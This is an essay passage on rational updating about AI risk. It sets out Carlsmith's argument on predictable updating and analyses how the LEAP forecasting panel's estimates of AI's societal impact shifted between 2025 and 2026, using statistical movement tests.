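The movement test uses a record of past estimates, whereas the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks people to consider their future ones. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes people who grew much more worried each time a better model came out, although they had expected better models. He argues that if you expect to be more worried on average when you see future AI, you should be more worried now.

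His example is GPT-6, which was hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". If it is, she will put the risk of catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Her estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But because the danger feels remote, she may guess that she would put the risk at only 20% even if the model were scary smart, which makes her current estimate 18%. If the model then turns out to be scary smart, as she thought likely, her estimate jumps to 50% because her earlier 18% was too low.

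Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These estimates implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived, and he realised that he would be more frightened than an 8% risk warranted when he faced it. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

The argument also applies to people who are waiting for particular evidence before they change their estimates. Suppose a sceptic says her estimate will stay below 0.1% until a leading journal publishes the case for worry. If she thinks this has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her estimate above 1%, her estimate should already be above 0.1%. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must think there is less than a 1% chance of their estimate ever falling to 99%.

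People can still rationally predict which way their estimates will probably move. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which you are in a boat and 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will soon see a sign saying so. You will probably see no sign, and your estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks that very capable AI will probably arrive and probably be safe can likewise expect her estimate to rise as the technology gets closer and fall once it proves safe. A jump to 50% would mean that she had learned something surprising or had started too low.

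The argument also depends on your later self judging better. A person with a phobia of flying knows she will think a crash much more likely once she boards, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI because that self will have seen more, though he calls this a judgement call. A sceptic could reply that she expects hype to frighten her without good reason, but to be consistent she should then also discount that fear when it comes.

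None of this is a reason to stick to an old figure. If someone whose estimate was 0.00002% comes to think 20% is right, her old estimate implied that she had almost no chance of ever moving so far. Carlsmith advises admitting that the old figure was wrong rather than holding down the new one for consistency. He also notes that his own concern varies from day to day, perhaps because nobody can keep all the arguments in mind at once.

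### The panel's repeated question

The LEAP panel has estimated twice, nine months apart, how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, using a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average answers, with 264 experts and superforecasters taking part both times.

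| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The question is about impact, not danger, so a rise doesn't mean that the panel became more worried about catastrophe.

The gap between the superforecasters and the experts fell from 0.36 to 0.17, but this may not mean that the superforecasters were catching up with better-informed experts. The public presumably knew least, yet it moved least, and its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. It is also doubtful that the superforecasters were less informed, since the Forecasting Research Institute found that they and the experts were about equally accurate on the 2022 tournament's resolved questions.

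If experts always hear news 2.5 months early, the other group won't catch up between the surveys, because both groups take in nine months of news in that time. For them to catch up, the experts' lead would have to shrink, perhaps because facts that only specialists knew in 2025 had become obvious to everyone by 2026.

Alternatively, everyone may have seen the same news and the superforecasters reacted more strongly, either because they were less sure of their earlier answers or because they overreacted. Chance could also explain the difference. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.9 for individual changes. If about 55 of the 264 were superforecasters, chance alone would make the two groups' changes differ by 0.19 or more about one time in six.

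Shared news explains the individual changes less well. About 15% of participants (roughly 40 people) rose by more than one level, and about 11% (roughly 29 people) fell by more than one. Those 29 either interpreted the news very differently from the rest or gave noisy answers.

The movement test could help tell which, but it needs each person's variance as well as her average level. The variance measures how widely she spreads her probability over the levels. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be rational if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. For a Bayesian, the expected squared change in her average level equals the expected fall in her variance.

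A rough calculation suggests that the panel moved too much. Since 26% of participants changed by more than one level, the average squared change was at least 0.26. The experts' combined forecast in spring 2026 still had a variance of about 1.3. If about half of that was each expert's own uncertainty, as Murphy and colleagues found across the panel's questions, a typical expert's variance was about 0.65. To justify the movement, that variance would have had to fall by at least 0.26, from at least 0.91, so the expert would have lost more than a quarter of her uncertainty about 2040 in nine months. That is possible, but noise probably explains part of the movement. The institute could check this directly, because panelists gave a probability for each level both times.

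### What repeated revisions would show

If a group's estimates rise in survey after survey, the earlier ones were probably too low, because rational forecasters would already have accounted for a rise they could predict. At their recent pace, the superforecasters' estimates would reach level 9 around mid-2028, and any superforecaster who expects to estimate 9 by then should do so now.

The size of the revisions matters more than their number. A Bayesian can expect many small rises if she also allows for a rare large fall. A forecast that climbs from 10% to 20% over five surveys is weak evidence of bias, because a Bayesian at 10% can have up to a 50% chance of reaching 20%. But the chance that ten unrelated Bayesian forecasts would all double is less than one in a thousand.

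Further surveys could help distinguish between these explanations. If the superforecasters were catching up, their estimates should keep moving toward the experts' and then level off, while the experts' estimates change little. If both groups are responding to the same news, their estimates should rise and fall together, including after months of disappointing AI progress. If their earlier estimates were biased, later ones should keep rising even when AI progresses only as fast as they predicted.

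Adding forecasters helps less than adding questions, because people who follow the same news make related revisions. If the revisions of any two forecasters have a correlation of 0.1, then 264 forecasters provide about as much information as ten independent ones. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations show how many questions a fair test might need. In one, a forecaster started with a belief of 60% when 50% was correct. A simple check of whether her average revision was zero detected the error 11% of the time with 10 independent questions, 20% with 30 and 52% with 100. The movement test hardly ever detected this error, but it detected moderate overreaction to evidence 62% of the time with 100 questions.

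Testing small probabilities takes many more questions. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement is at least 3. Questions that start at 10% and resolve produce an average movement of 0.09 each, so about 34 would be enough. If the questions started at 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction, it would take about 800.

A survey could test Carlsmith's point more easily by asking panelists what they expect their own answer to be in a year. If someone's expected answer is higher than her present one, the two are inconsistent, and researchers can see this without knowing the outcome.

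The panel has already provided some of the data needed for such a test on catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports panelists' estimates of the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If progress proves rapid and the experts who said 10% then say 30%, the speed of progress can't justify the increase, because their earlier estimate already assumed it. They would have to cite other evidence or accept that 10% had been too low.
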